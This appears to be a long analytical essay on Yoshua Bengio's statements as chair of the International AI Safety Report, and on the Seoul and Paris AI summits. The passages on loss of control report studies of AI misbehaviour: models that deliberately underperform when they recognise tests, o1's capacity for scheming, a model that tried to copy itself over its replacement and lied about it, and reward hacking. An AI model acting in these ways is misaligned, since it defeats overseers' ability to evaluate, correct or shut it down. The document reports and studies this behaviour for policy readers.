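# Yoshua Bengio's statements as chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2024–2025

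## The report and the powers of its chair

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to found deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He has chaired the International AI Safety Report since November 2023, and by July 2026 he was also co-chairing the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

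The International AI Safety Report is a survey, written for governments, of research on what the most advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how that harm could be reduced by technical means. It began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the last day of the summit, set out the plan. The 29 countries represented there and the European Union agreed to support the work, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. The writers were to summarise existing research rather than do their own. Representatives of the countries would advise, Britain would supply a secretariat, and the report would inform policy without recommending any.

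The rules for the work followed three months later. According to the UK government's press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, they were inspired by the practice of bodies such as the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas the chair has the final say on the AI report.

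The report covers general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the system behind ChatGPT. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) distinguishes this from "artificial general intelligence", a possible future system that would equal or beat people at nearly all mental tasks. General-purpose AI is a much weaker concept and already exists. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little or no human oversight, for instance by browsing the web and sending emails. Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

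The first version, an interim report, came out on 17 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year and began a series of Key Updates, short reports between full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and risks. The second, on safeguards, came out on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The 2026 report appeared on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India.

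### What the chair decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 short numbered paragraphs. The chair has ultimate responsibility for a report and final authority over its scope, the choice of writers, and the content, down to the wording. The chair also appoints senior advisers to support the writers.

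Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice during the work on each report, with the chair presiding. The secretariat handles recruitment and administration, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair on who should write the report and how to make it suitable for policymakers.

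When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first seek consensus, and if they find none, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final draft, and any who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government can therefore record an objection through its nominee but cannot remove text. In the interim report, only Ireland's nominee recorded a differing view.

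Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the report's scope. This is the least conspicuous of the chair's powers and may well be the strongest. The 2025 report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the next report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped these four sections but kept the one on loss of control. In the foreword, Bengio writes that careful analysis is worth most at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the wider ground. He made the change after what he called extensive consultation. His reasons are respectable, and neither edition recommends a policy, but the choice of scope still affects which dangers ministers read about.

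### Neutral reports and an unregulated chair

Paragraph 11 of the rules reads: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." Like the neighbouring paragraphs on impartiality and the honest presentation of disagreement, it is worded as a rule about reports. The rules have no clause on what the chair may say in a speech, interview or newspaper article, whether as chair or in a private capacity. They also have no clause on the chair's outside posts, length of term or removal.

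Paragraph 7 comes closest to a rule about the chair's other commitments. It calls for openness about the interests of everyone who contributes. The later editions comply at least in form. From the first Key Update onwards, Bengio's affiliations in the list of contributors include LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025.

The rules do not mention the chair's public life, but the omission is little evidence of intent. Officials wrote the rules in the three months after Bletchley, with two publications in mind, and may not have considered the subject. The text shows only that a policy recommendation would break the rules if it appeared in a report, but not if the chair made it in an interview.

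Bengio has sometimes distinguished his own views from his statements as chair. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the launch of the 2026 report, he said that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, specifying that he was speaking as an AI researcher, not as chair. Earlier in the interview, he said that AI was advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". That comes close to a call for action, but the interviewer does not note the capacity in which he was speaking.

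The gap was due for review. The 2024 text called for the rules to be revised before any further reports, and it limited the sections on organisation and procedure, which include the chair's powers, to the first two publications. The web page that carries the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only one change since it was first published, a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. The government has also moved the report to a separate website, so a revised text could have been published there without appearing in that log.

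Since October 2025, the contributors page in the reports has included a notice that the Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The notice protects the governments whose nominees sit on the panel but does not mention the chair.

### Responsible for the report, but not its voice

The interim report, the 2025 report and the first Key Update share a disclaimer that at first seems to contradict itself. It states that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual writer or adviser, or of the supporting governments. Two sentences later, it states that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and has overseen it from beginning to end.

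The two halves are consistent if responsibility means answering for the quality of the summary, since a report that sets out disagreements among experts must contain views that its chair rejects. Taken literally, though, the old wording meant that Bengio agreed with nothing in the report, which would be very odd given that he chose the writers and had the final say on the wording. In the 2026 report the disclaimer became "does not necessarily represent", which is more accurate. It leaves open how far Bengio agrees with the report, so a reader who wants to know has to compare the text with what he says elsewhere.

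Bengio also writes in his own name in the reports, in signed forewords and in passages titled "chair's note". The note in the interim report covers procedure and plans for the next edition. The note in the 2025 report covers o3, an OpenAI model whose test results came out after writing ended on 5 December 2024. The 2024 rules do not provide for such notes, but because a note is part of a report, it is subject to the ban on recommendations, unlike a speech given on the same day.

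### Independence from the British government

Britain commissioned and published the report, owns its copyright and hosts its secretariat in the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In the interim report, Bengio thanked the British government for its operational support and said it had been important to him that the government agreed "the scientists writing this report should have complete independence". *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) repeats the remark word for word.

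The UK government makes a stronger claim on its web page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Officials wrote that there was "no industry or government influence" over the content, and that the chair and writers considered all the feedback and included it where needed. The claim of no influence is hard to reconcile with the procedure, in which government nominees, some of them civil servants, commented on drafts and the secretariat coordinated the edits that followed. The rules do ensure that no government could dictate the text, because they gave Bengio the final decision. The only other evidence of independence is the assurances of the two parties to the agreement.

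Part of the secretariat sits at Mila, the Montreal AI institute of which Bengio was scientific director when the 2025 report came out. Mila supplied two of the ten secretariat members listed in that report and five of the fourteen listed in the 2026 report. In a January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government undertook to provide the secretariat until a suitable international home was found, with Bengio continuing as chair for 2025. A year later, the British institute and Mila were still running the secretariat, and Bengio was still chair.

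### Companies: shut out, then invited to comment

In his chair's note to the interim report, Bengio explained that he took no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest. The writers still cited published company research and marked each such reference with an asterisk, including any preprint with at least half its authors at an AI company. The exclusion of private-sector representatives was not quite complete, since Japan's nominee to the advisory panel, Hiroaki Kitano, came from the Sony Group.

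In the same note, Bengio announced that the policy would end. He wrote that companies had driven most of the recent advances and were also researching how to assess and reduce risk, so a report written without them would miss evidence. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit material for the next edition.

The 2025 report accordingly lists 14 industry reviewers, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 report lists 18, adding OpenAI and dropping Zhipu. Reviewers comment on a draft, and the writers and the chair decide what to do with the comments. Companies therefore do not write the text, but the conflict of interest that worried Bengio in 2024 remains. Readers have only the reviewers' names and the asterisks to go by, because neither edition shows which changes a company asked for or obtained.

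### From 30 countries to 29

The panel for the 2025 report had nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports nominees from 29 countries and the same three organisations for the next edition. The drop is easy to miss in that report because it usually combines the two in the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations".

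The missing country is the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. The UK government's list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel, dated 4 July 2025, still included a US nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the first Key Update in October still gave the number of countries as 30. The nominee was no longer listed by February 2026. At the launch, Bengio confirmed that the United States had withheld its backing, saying that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He reacted mildly in public, saying "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

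Nobody has established why the administration refused. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international efforts in general, as it did from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's questions about the decision. The refusal did not delay publication, because governments do not sign reports under the 2024 rules. A country without a nominee gives up its chance to comment and have a dissent printed.

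## What Bengio said about catastrophic risk when presenting the reports

None of the five forewords Bengio signed between May 2024 and February 2026 mentions human extinction or loss of control. The reports discuss both, with many qualifications. Bengio also spoke of both at a public presentation in Paris in February 2025, with far fewer qualifications. As chair, he therefore sounded more alarming when talking about the report than when writing in it.

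### May 2024: "clear the fog"

In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that AI could greatly improve people's lives but also posed risks of harm, which he did not name. He wrote more about the disagreements among experts, arguing that setting them out honestly would help policymakers and prompt research to "clear the fog". He used the same image in a video that the British government released, according to *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, an article by the technology trade body techUK. In his chair's note, he asked for the next edition to say more about unequal access to AI around the world and AI's effect on the environment, neither of which has much to do with losing control of AI.

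In the UK government's press release of 17 May 2024, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Bengio said in equally general terms that it was "incumbent on all of us" to reduce the risks together, given the size of the possible effects and the uncertainty about where the technology was heading. Officials, rather than Bengio, used the phrase "extreme risks" in the release, applying it to large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control.

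In a post on his own website named after the report, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio listed loss of control among the possible malfunctions, after product safety and bias. He noted that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested". But his last takeaway was that societies and policymakers should use their power to shape AI "as soon as possible", because nobody knew when AI would reach human level. The report had said only that the decisions of societies and governments would determine the future of AI, without attaching a deadline. Bengio's addition was small, since the report's conclusion appealed to the precautionary principle and to an "urgent need" to build consensus and fund work on the risks.

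The interim report found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because they were too limited. For future systems, some thought loss of control "implausible", some thought it "likely", and others thought it unlikely but harmful enough to deserve attention. According to the report, this disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood.

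The report cited mixed evidence on whether more capable systems are harder to control. Chatbots had learned to shift their stated opinions towards the user's, which earned them better ratings, and more capable systems can find more such ways to game an objective. On the other hand, better training tools had made some recent systems easier to control even though they were more capable. The report added that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in catastrophe, noting that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. Bengio left this discussion out of his public summaries that month, which made them vaguer than the report but no more frightening.

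### The two conditions in the 2025 report

The 2025 report explains more fully how loss of control might come about. In the "passive" form, people hand over decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, out of trust or because competition rewards speed. In the "active" form, which the report concentrates on, a system works against human control. According to the report, the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on two conditions.

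The first is capability. A system would need abilities that let it undermine control. The International AI Safety Report listed ten candidates that researchers had proposed, including deceiving people, recognising its situation, copying itself, developing cyberweapons and building better AI systems. Nobody knew which combination would be enough. The threshold also depends on the system's surroundings, such as the tools it can use and the safeguards around it.

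The second condition is use, since a system that could undermine control might never do so. Someone might instruct it to. Or it might be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend. The writers described two ways in which training can cause this:

- Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one study, people working under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing and less true, some with invented quotations.
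- A system may draw the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Researchers trained one to pick up a coin in a video game, but because the coin always lay in the same spot, the system learned to go to that spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it.

The International AI Safety Report found mixed evidence on whether such faults become easier or harder to fix as systems improve, and treated the question as open. It also reviewed mathematical work suggesting that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to escape supervision, because a supervisor might interfere. It warned against reading too much into this work, because some of the key models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way.

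The International AI Safety Report judged that AI had made a "modest" advance toward meeting these two conditions since May 2024. Its main example was o1, then OpenAI's newest system. A research organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI reported that it had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning achieving goals by evading oversight. Experts still agreed that existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. The report considered the necessary capabilities unlikely to appear within several years, but could not rule this out if progress became extremely rapid.

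Some of the wording had also become stronger. The interim report of May 2024 said that the middle group of experts saw a "low-likelihood" risk, and the 2025 report changed this to "modest-likelihood". The interim report's section on loss of control mentioned extinction only when quoting a public statement by several hundred AI researchers, and it noted that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 report described loss of control as one of the concerns behind that statement, and it began the section with extinction, as an outcome to which some experts give credence. These edits are small and may simply reflect new drafters or new evidence, but they all moved the text closer to Bengio's own view, and he had the final say on wording. Nothing published shows whether he asked for them.

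Bengio's launch statement in 2025 was firmer than the one in 2024. In Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), he said that AI presented significant risks "that must be carefully managed by governments worldwide", but he did not say how governments should manage them.

### The chair's note on o3

Bengio's most substantial signed passage on risk is the chair's note on o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. Bengio plotted the model's scores against those of earlier models on four tests: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), AIME (a mathematics competition for elite students), ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning) and SWE-bench (real software problems). Overall, o3 did markedly better than any previous model, and on some tests it beat many, though not all, human experts. On a key test of abstract reasoning, it made a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had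 until recently thought out of reach.

He inferred from this that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He thought the scores suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limits through "inference scaling", which means letting a model use more computing power on each problem. This makes a model expensive to run, but he pointed to the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were lowering the cost. He also wanted to know how much AI developers might speed up their work by using AI themselves.

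Bengio was more tentative about what the test scores meant for risk. He wrote that earlier gains in science and programming had produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks, so the trend could have "profound implications". He said only that the results were relevant to loss of control. He left open how o3 would perform on open-ended tasks outside the tests, and he had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He added that the same abilities might help to prevent malfunctions and misuse. Later models have far exceeded these scores. Several reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to the first Key Update, and by late 2026 the best models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025.

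The note affected how people read the whole report, because several of the key findings are marked with a reference to it. One of these is the finding on the "evidence dilemma", the report's term for the choice policymakers face between acting early on thin evidence, at the risk of useless or unnecessary measures, and waiting for proof that may come too late. Bengio presented o3 as an example of the dilemma. He called only for urgent research into the safety implications, which the ban on policy recommendations does not prevent.

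### The École normale supérieure, February 2025

On 6 February, eight days after publication, Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure, a university in Paris. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that he started with familiar harms, such as fake content online, and said there was steadily more proof of others, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. In the longer term, he feared a loss of control to AI systems that might act from "their own will to survive". He was most scared by "the possibility that humanity could disappear within 10 years". He called this terrifying and said he did not know why more people failed to realise it.

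Strictly speaking, Bengio did not contradict the International AI Safety Report. He called extinction a possibility without giving a probability, and the report notes that some experts take that risk seriously. But its section on loss of control gives no ten-year date for extinction, and it also includes the view of experts who find the whole scenario implausible. Anyone who knew the report only from these remarks would have mistaken one end of the range of expert opinion for its message.

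The "will to survive" is also a loose description of the report's argument. The report illustrates this argument with a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The system cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to make itself hard to switch off, even without any attachment to life. The report also says that words such as "scheming" do not imply sentience. Bengio may well have meant the same thing, and the English may be a translation, but a lay audience could easily have taken him to mean that AI systems want to live.

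In the chair's note, Bengio had treated DeepSeek's R1 as evidence about costs, but in Paris he said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety". The International AI Safety Report similarly warned that competition between companies or countries can lead them to accept larger risks. In the newspaper's account, Bengio offered no evidence that any rival had cut its safety work in response to DeepSeek.

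He also called for heavier international regulation and more spending on safety research, which he said received "a tiny fraction" of investment in AI. He said that without government intervention, he did not know "how we're going to get through this". The drafting rules for the report he was presenting would have excluded that appeal. The Sun does not report him saying that he spoke only for himself.

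### From the Key Updates to February 2026

The first Key Update, published in October 2025, attributed most of the year's gains to new training methods and to extra computing power during use, much as Bengio had expected in his chair's note. His caution about performance outside the tests had also been justified, at least up to then. In a simulated software firm, the best AI agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks.

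In the foreword, Bengio wrote that the advances created new challenges for biological risk, cyber security and the "oversight of AI systems themselves". The last phrase is the closest he came to mentioning loss of control in any of the five forewords. It refers to a small number of studies in which models recognised that researchers were testing them and produced misleading results, for instance by deliberately underperforming. If a model behaves differently under test, its developers learn less about what it will do in use, and the writers said this could raise the risk of losing control after release. They cautioned that most of the evidence came from theory and laboratory experiments, and that some research suggested these abilities were not yet good enough to cause harm in practice.

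Bengio was more balanced in the foreword to the second Key Update. He saw "tangible progress" in training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but wrote that it was often uncertain how well the measures worked. Figures in the update support both points. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Developers also reported that prompt injection attacks, which use inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, were succeeding less often. However, attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

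By the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio was arguing that the evidence increasingly supported his view. He told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that nobody could be "in total denial" now that empirical evidence was appearing. The interviewer cited early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. The 2026 report partly supports him. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. But they also repeated that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

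Calling the risk "only theoretical" is too strong. The interim report had already cited cases in which AI systems learned, unprompted, to create false beliefs in others because it helped them reach a goal, and the 2025 report included the tests of o1. The evidence, thin at first, had grown by 2025, but the outcome Bengio fears most was still an extrapolation.

### Complaints about tone and framing

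The first recorded objection came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the report's advisory panel, who found the general tone of the interim report "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but worried that its language could still leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then give the report less attention. He also asked for more on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

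The reports sound negative partly because they were commissioned to cover risks and not benefits, and such a report will seem gloomy however it is phrased. Bengio published no direct answer to Seoighe, but a passage in the 2025 edition reads like one. Its key findings include the statement that "AI does not happen to us". The 2025 edition concedes that uncertainty can evoke fatalism, but says the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. It does not mention Seoighe, and the interim report had already used similar language about choice. The 2026 edition did less to address his request on human rights, because its narrower scope left that subject largely to other bodies. His point about tone applies more strongly to Bengio's remarks at the École normale supérieure than to anything in the forewords.

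The other objection is to the report's whole idea of safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the 2025 edition a week after it appeared. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in systems made up of software, people and organisations. In this discipline, whether software is safe depends on where and how people use it. The report's glossary, by contrast, defines the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and defines a "system" as models plus components such as user interfaces, leaving out the users.

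Dobbe argued that the writers had therefore confused safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do grave harm in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots cope because they have training and real-time measurements. He also objected to the report describing harm from malfunctions as "unintended". He held that developers are responsible for preventing malfunctions they can foresee, and that the emphasis on users' intentions obscures this. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that people should use simpler systems in many safety-critical settings.

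Dobbe's criticism applies directly to loss of control. The International AI Safety Report gives most of its space on this subject to the active scenario, where the danger lies in what a model can do and tends to do. Dobbe's approach fits the passive scenario much better, where the failure lies in how organisations delegate and stop checking. The report notes that researchers had studied the passive scenario very little. Bengio had also called AI safety a "socio-technical" subject in his 2024 blog post, so he could hardly reject Dobbe's premise. His best defence is that governments had asked for a survey of technical methods. Dobbe did credit the report for a short passage on system safety, but regretted its absence from the executive summary.

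Bengio did not answer Dobbe in print either, but the project moved closer to Dobbe's field. Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with Dobbe on analysing hazards in AI systems, joined the writing group for the Key Updates and the 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues listed Dobbe among that report's informal reviewers and added sections on people's tendency to over-trust automated systems and society's capacity to absorb AI failures.

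## What Bengio said about the Seoul and Paris summits

Bengio praised the Seoul summit of May 2024 and criticised the Paris summit of February 2025. He judged both by whether companies and governments accepted limits on dangerous AI. At Seoul, 16 companies did so on paper. By the Paris summit, the subject was almost absent from the official programme.

### Seoul: a welcome with a condition

On 21 May 2024, four days after the interim report came out, Britain and South Korea opened the Seoul summit by announcing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies. The 16 signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

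Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became "intolerable" and describe how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies agreed to take advice on the thresholds, including from their home governments where appropriate, but each would write its own framework. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government.

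Bengio said he was pleased with the companies' voluntary commitment, and he singled out their promise to "halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make the models safe. He added that the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", but did not say which ones. His summary of the promise was also a little generous, since it did not address who decides when a risk is extreme.

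The press release introduced him as "lead author" of the International Scientific Report. His title was chair, but either description publicly linked his call for regulation to a report that may not recommend any. The British government published the remark, so its press office evidently saw no conflict. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, also raised regulation in the same release, saying that the commitments helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

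The companies' record supports Bengio's condition. Laura Caroli noted in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that many signatories had published frameworks by the time of the Paris summit. The AI blogger thezvi reviewed three of the new ones in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. xAI had marked every page of its framework as a draft and admitted that its plans for dealing with loss of control were "not fully developed". Microsoft promised to stop development if things got bad enough, but left the decision to its executives, and the blogger saw nothing practical to stop them from working around the document. He still thought Microsoft's framework was better than he had expected.

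### Paris changes the subject

France called its meeting of 10–11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and "action" largely meant adoption and investment. The summit drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at the Bletchley summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments there to invest more than €109 billion in AI in France. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). The Seoul frameworks were also due by the Paris summit, but CSIS found that none of the companies presented its framework there; they showed new products instead.

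The summit's declaration, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, carries the names of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It lists six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation

One short paragraph of the Paris summit statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and "notes" the voluntary commitments. The only specific danger it mentions is the risk to "information integrity". It does not mention loss of control, AI-assisted weapons, or the shared thresholds that 27 countries had agreed to develop nine months earlier.

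The declaration also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which was published twelve days before the summit, but it reaffirms support for a planned UN scientific panel on AI.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris declaration, though only Britain's objection resembles Bengio's. British officials complained that the declaration lacked clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

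### Fu Ying on openness and cooperation

CSIS called Bengio "omnipresent" during the week of the Paris summit, but he appeared at the side events. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the organisers had pushed the safety report into "a back room" while executives took the main stage.

In an interview before the Paris summit, Bengio supported the French aim of spreading AI's benefits around the world. He thought the earlier summits had helped, but that their measures fell far short of what was needed. He argued that losing control of AI could do such severe harm that governments should apply the precautionary principle and act before scientists agree. He also presented the report at the École normale supérieure, where he gave a much starker warning.

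Bengio's best-known exchange of the week was with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University. They spoke on a panel at a Tony Blair Institute forum. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* places the panel just before the summit, while Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) dates Fu's remarks to the summit's opening day. Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" report, which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese translation, and said she had not finished it.

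Bengio and Fu disagreed about open-source AI, which developers release for others to inspect, use and modify. Fu argued that openness lets more people find and fix faults, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also gives criminals access to the technology, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT.

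Both arguments can be true, and which matters more depends on how dangerous the model is. A developer cannot recall copies of a model after an outsider finds a fault, and this matters more if the model could help someone build a weapon. For weaker models, Fu's argument is better, and Bengio partly concedes it.

Fu said that AI science was advancing while relations between China and the United States were getting worse, and she blamed American efforts to block Chinese technology. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and former Google chief Eric Schmidt in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the two countries worked together, but that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other. Neither account gives a reply from Bengio on this point. The BBC described the exchanges as "heated", but in the Tsinghua account Fu praised the report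 and quoted with approval its line on the choices open to societies and governments. She was closer to Bengio on the need to manage the risks jointly than the summit's declaration was.

### The second day and the verdict

On 11 February, Bengio presented the report at a conference that the think tank Renaissance Numérique organised with Microsoft and Impact AI. *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025) summarises the talk. Bengio began by saying that the report was not political, made no recommendations and set no priorities. He then described recent experiments in which an AI system read that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself over the new version, and lied when asked about it. He called this "interesting, but not really funny" because later systems might do the same without being caught.

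He was probably referring to tests that Apollo Research had published two months earlier. In those tests, the threat of shutdown was part of a fictional scenario, the models did not really escape, and they lied only some of the time. The summary of his talk omits these details, which matter for judging how near the danger is.

He ended by saying that competition was pushing companies to invest in capabilities rather than safety, and that they lacked an incentive such as liability or the threat of legal action. He did not formally recommend creating one, but his diagnosis points only to that kind of remedy.

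Bengio responded to the summit in a three-sentence post on X, which thezvi reprinted in full. He credited the summit with important discussions, notably on innovation in health and the environment, but said the promises of such innovation would come true only if governments addressed "with realism" the risks of the most advanced models. He wrote that "science shows that AI poses major risks" within a time that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity."

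The phrase "science shows" expresses more certainty about timing than anything in the 2025 report. It is fair for cyber and biological risks, for which the report documented growing evidence. But the report found that expert opinion on loss of control within the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. How seriously leaders should take such a risk is also partly a question of values, which a survey of research cannot settle.

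Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity, but his list of neglected subjects began with the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI. In Davies's Euronews report, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the declaration's language a step backwards. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute complained instead that the text neglected harms AI was already causing.

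### The case for Paris

The French hosts made a serious case about who should have a say in AI, which Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, set out that week in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*. Bouverot (2025) wrote that AI will change life everywhere, so people should not have to submit to a revolution led by "a handful of tech giants". She argued that countries in Africa and Asia wanted to build AI, not merely buy it, and that this required shared datasets, open models and cheaper computing. She also wrote that Europe should not hold itself back through "excessive caution".

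This stemmed from a suspicion of talk about catastrophe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the French government's AI commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired, suggested that established companies benefit when fear of AI justifies rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. On this view, a summit limited to extreme risks helps the companies it is meant to restrain.

However, a danger can be real even when it is a convenient pretext, and the hosts had interests of their own. Transformer pointed out that a former French digital minister had co-founded Mistral, which the summit promoted heavily. Bengio wanted both wider participation and discussion of severe risk, which were compatible.

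JD Vance, the American vice president, said more bluntly in his speech that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). His best evidence came from European privacy law, whose compliance costs weigh most on small firms. Some had found it easier to block European users altogether. Vance also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit.

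The political theorist Rob Reich replied, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), that DeepSeek's success had undermined the idea that safety advocacy merely protects big companies. DeepSeek's success doesn't show this, because a newcomer can succeed under light rules and still suffer under heavy ones. Liability, the remedy Bengio had named on the day Vance spoke, is a better answer. It doesn't require a licence or official approval, and it costs most to firms whose products do harm, though small firms might struggle to insure themselves.

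Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, defended the outcome on different grounds. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) called existential risk a distraction from dangers that need managing now: chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-experts, disinformation and cyberattacks. He wanted government institutes to keep testing models for these dangers and for bias. He therefore shared much of Bengio's agenda and mainly rejected the concern about AI escaping control.

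MacCarthy's argument about the declaration is weak. He regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed it, but disinformation is the only danger on his list that it mentions. His better example is the British government's decision, days later, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focus it on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

### Timing, evidence and the purpose of summits

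Part of the disagreement was about how soon severe risks may arrive. Bouverot had said before the summit that there was no evidence of AI escaping human control. That agreed with the report as a statement about existing systems, but Bengio was looking further ahead. In October 2025 he predicted that major risks could appear in five to ten years, but urged people to prepare for them to come sooner (Fortune, 2025). If international rules take years to negotiate, even his longer estimate makes 2025 a reasonable time to start. The 2026 report still found that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, so it is not yet known whether his forecast is right.

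The sides also disagreed about whether policy should wait for stronger evidence. MacCarthy's approach, to test for known dangers and act on the results, is sensible as long as the tests can be trusted. But the 2026 report found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens his approach, including for the dangers he cares about most. Even with evidence of a problem, a government still has to decide which law to pass. At a later session with ministers, Bengio and the social scientist Alondra Nelson noted that a layer of "policy options" was missing between the science and legislation, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*.

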